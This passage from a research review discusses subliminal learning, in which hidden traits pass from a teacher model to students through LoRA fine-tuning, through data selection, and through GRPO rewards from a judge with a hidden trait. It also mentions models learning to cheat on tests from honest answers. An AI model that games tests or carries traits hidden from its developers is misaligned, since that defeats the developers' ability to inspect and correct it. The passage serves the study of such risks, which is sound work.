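| 32 | 50.4% |
| 128 | 37.1% |
| 512 | 10.3% |

When Nief and colleagues trained all of the model's weights, the effect disappeared. It also largely disappeared when the system prompt in testing differed from the one in training. At rank 32, for example, removing the student's usual system prompt reduced the 50.4% to 12.9%. A preference for dolphins did not transfer at any rank, and another model, Llama 3.1, showed no subliminal learning. They conclude that the effect is an artifact of LoRA and an unreliable way for a trait to spread.

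That conclusion is only partly reassuring. Many developers use LoRA, and *Steering RL Training* used it at rank 32. The effect also appeared reliably in the original experiments with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, which were fine-tuned through an OpenAI service whose methods are not public. Hadley and Gultepe report transfer in a Llama model as well. A developer who tests a student under one system prompt could also miss a trait that appears under another.

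Subliminal learning probably doesn't explain most of the cheating learned from honest answers. It should work best when the teacher and student are the same model, but the examples came from GPT-4o-mini and had a similar effect on other models. The visible reasoning about tests is a simpler explanation. A hidden signal may still have contributed when GPT-4o-mini trained on its own outputs, where the effect was strongest.

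According to *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), later work found that a model can also pass a trait to a student by selecting training data that it didn't write. Of the ways to use a model's preferences, this is the most similar to filtering. A developer who uses a flawed model to pick training examples may therefore pass on more than the errors visible in any one choice.

A reward can transmit a trait in the same way. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) used GRPO to train students only on their own outputs, scored by a judge with a hidden trait. They tested 48 combinations of student, trait, text type and method of giving the judge its trait. In some of them, the student acquired the trait even though it never received any text from the judge.
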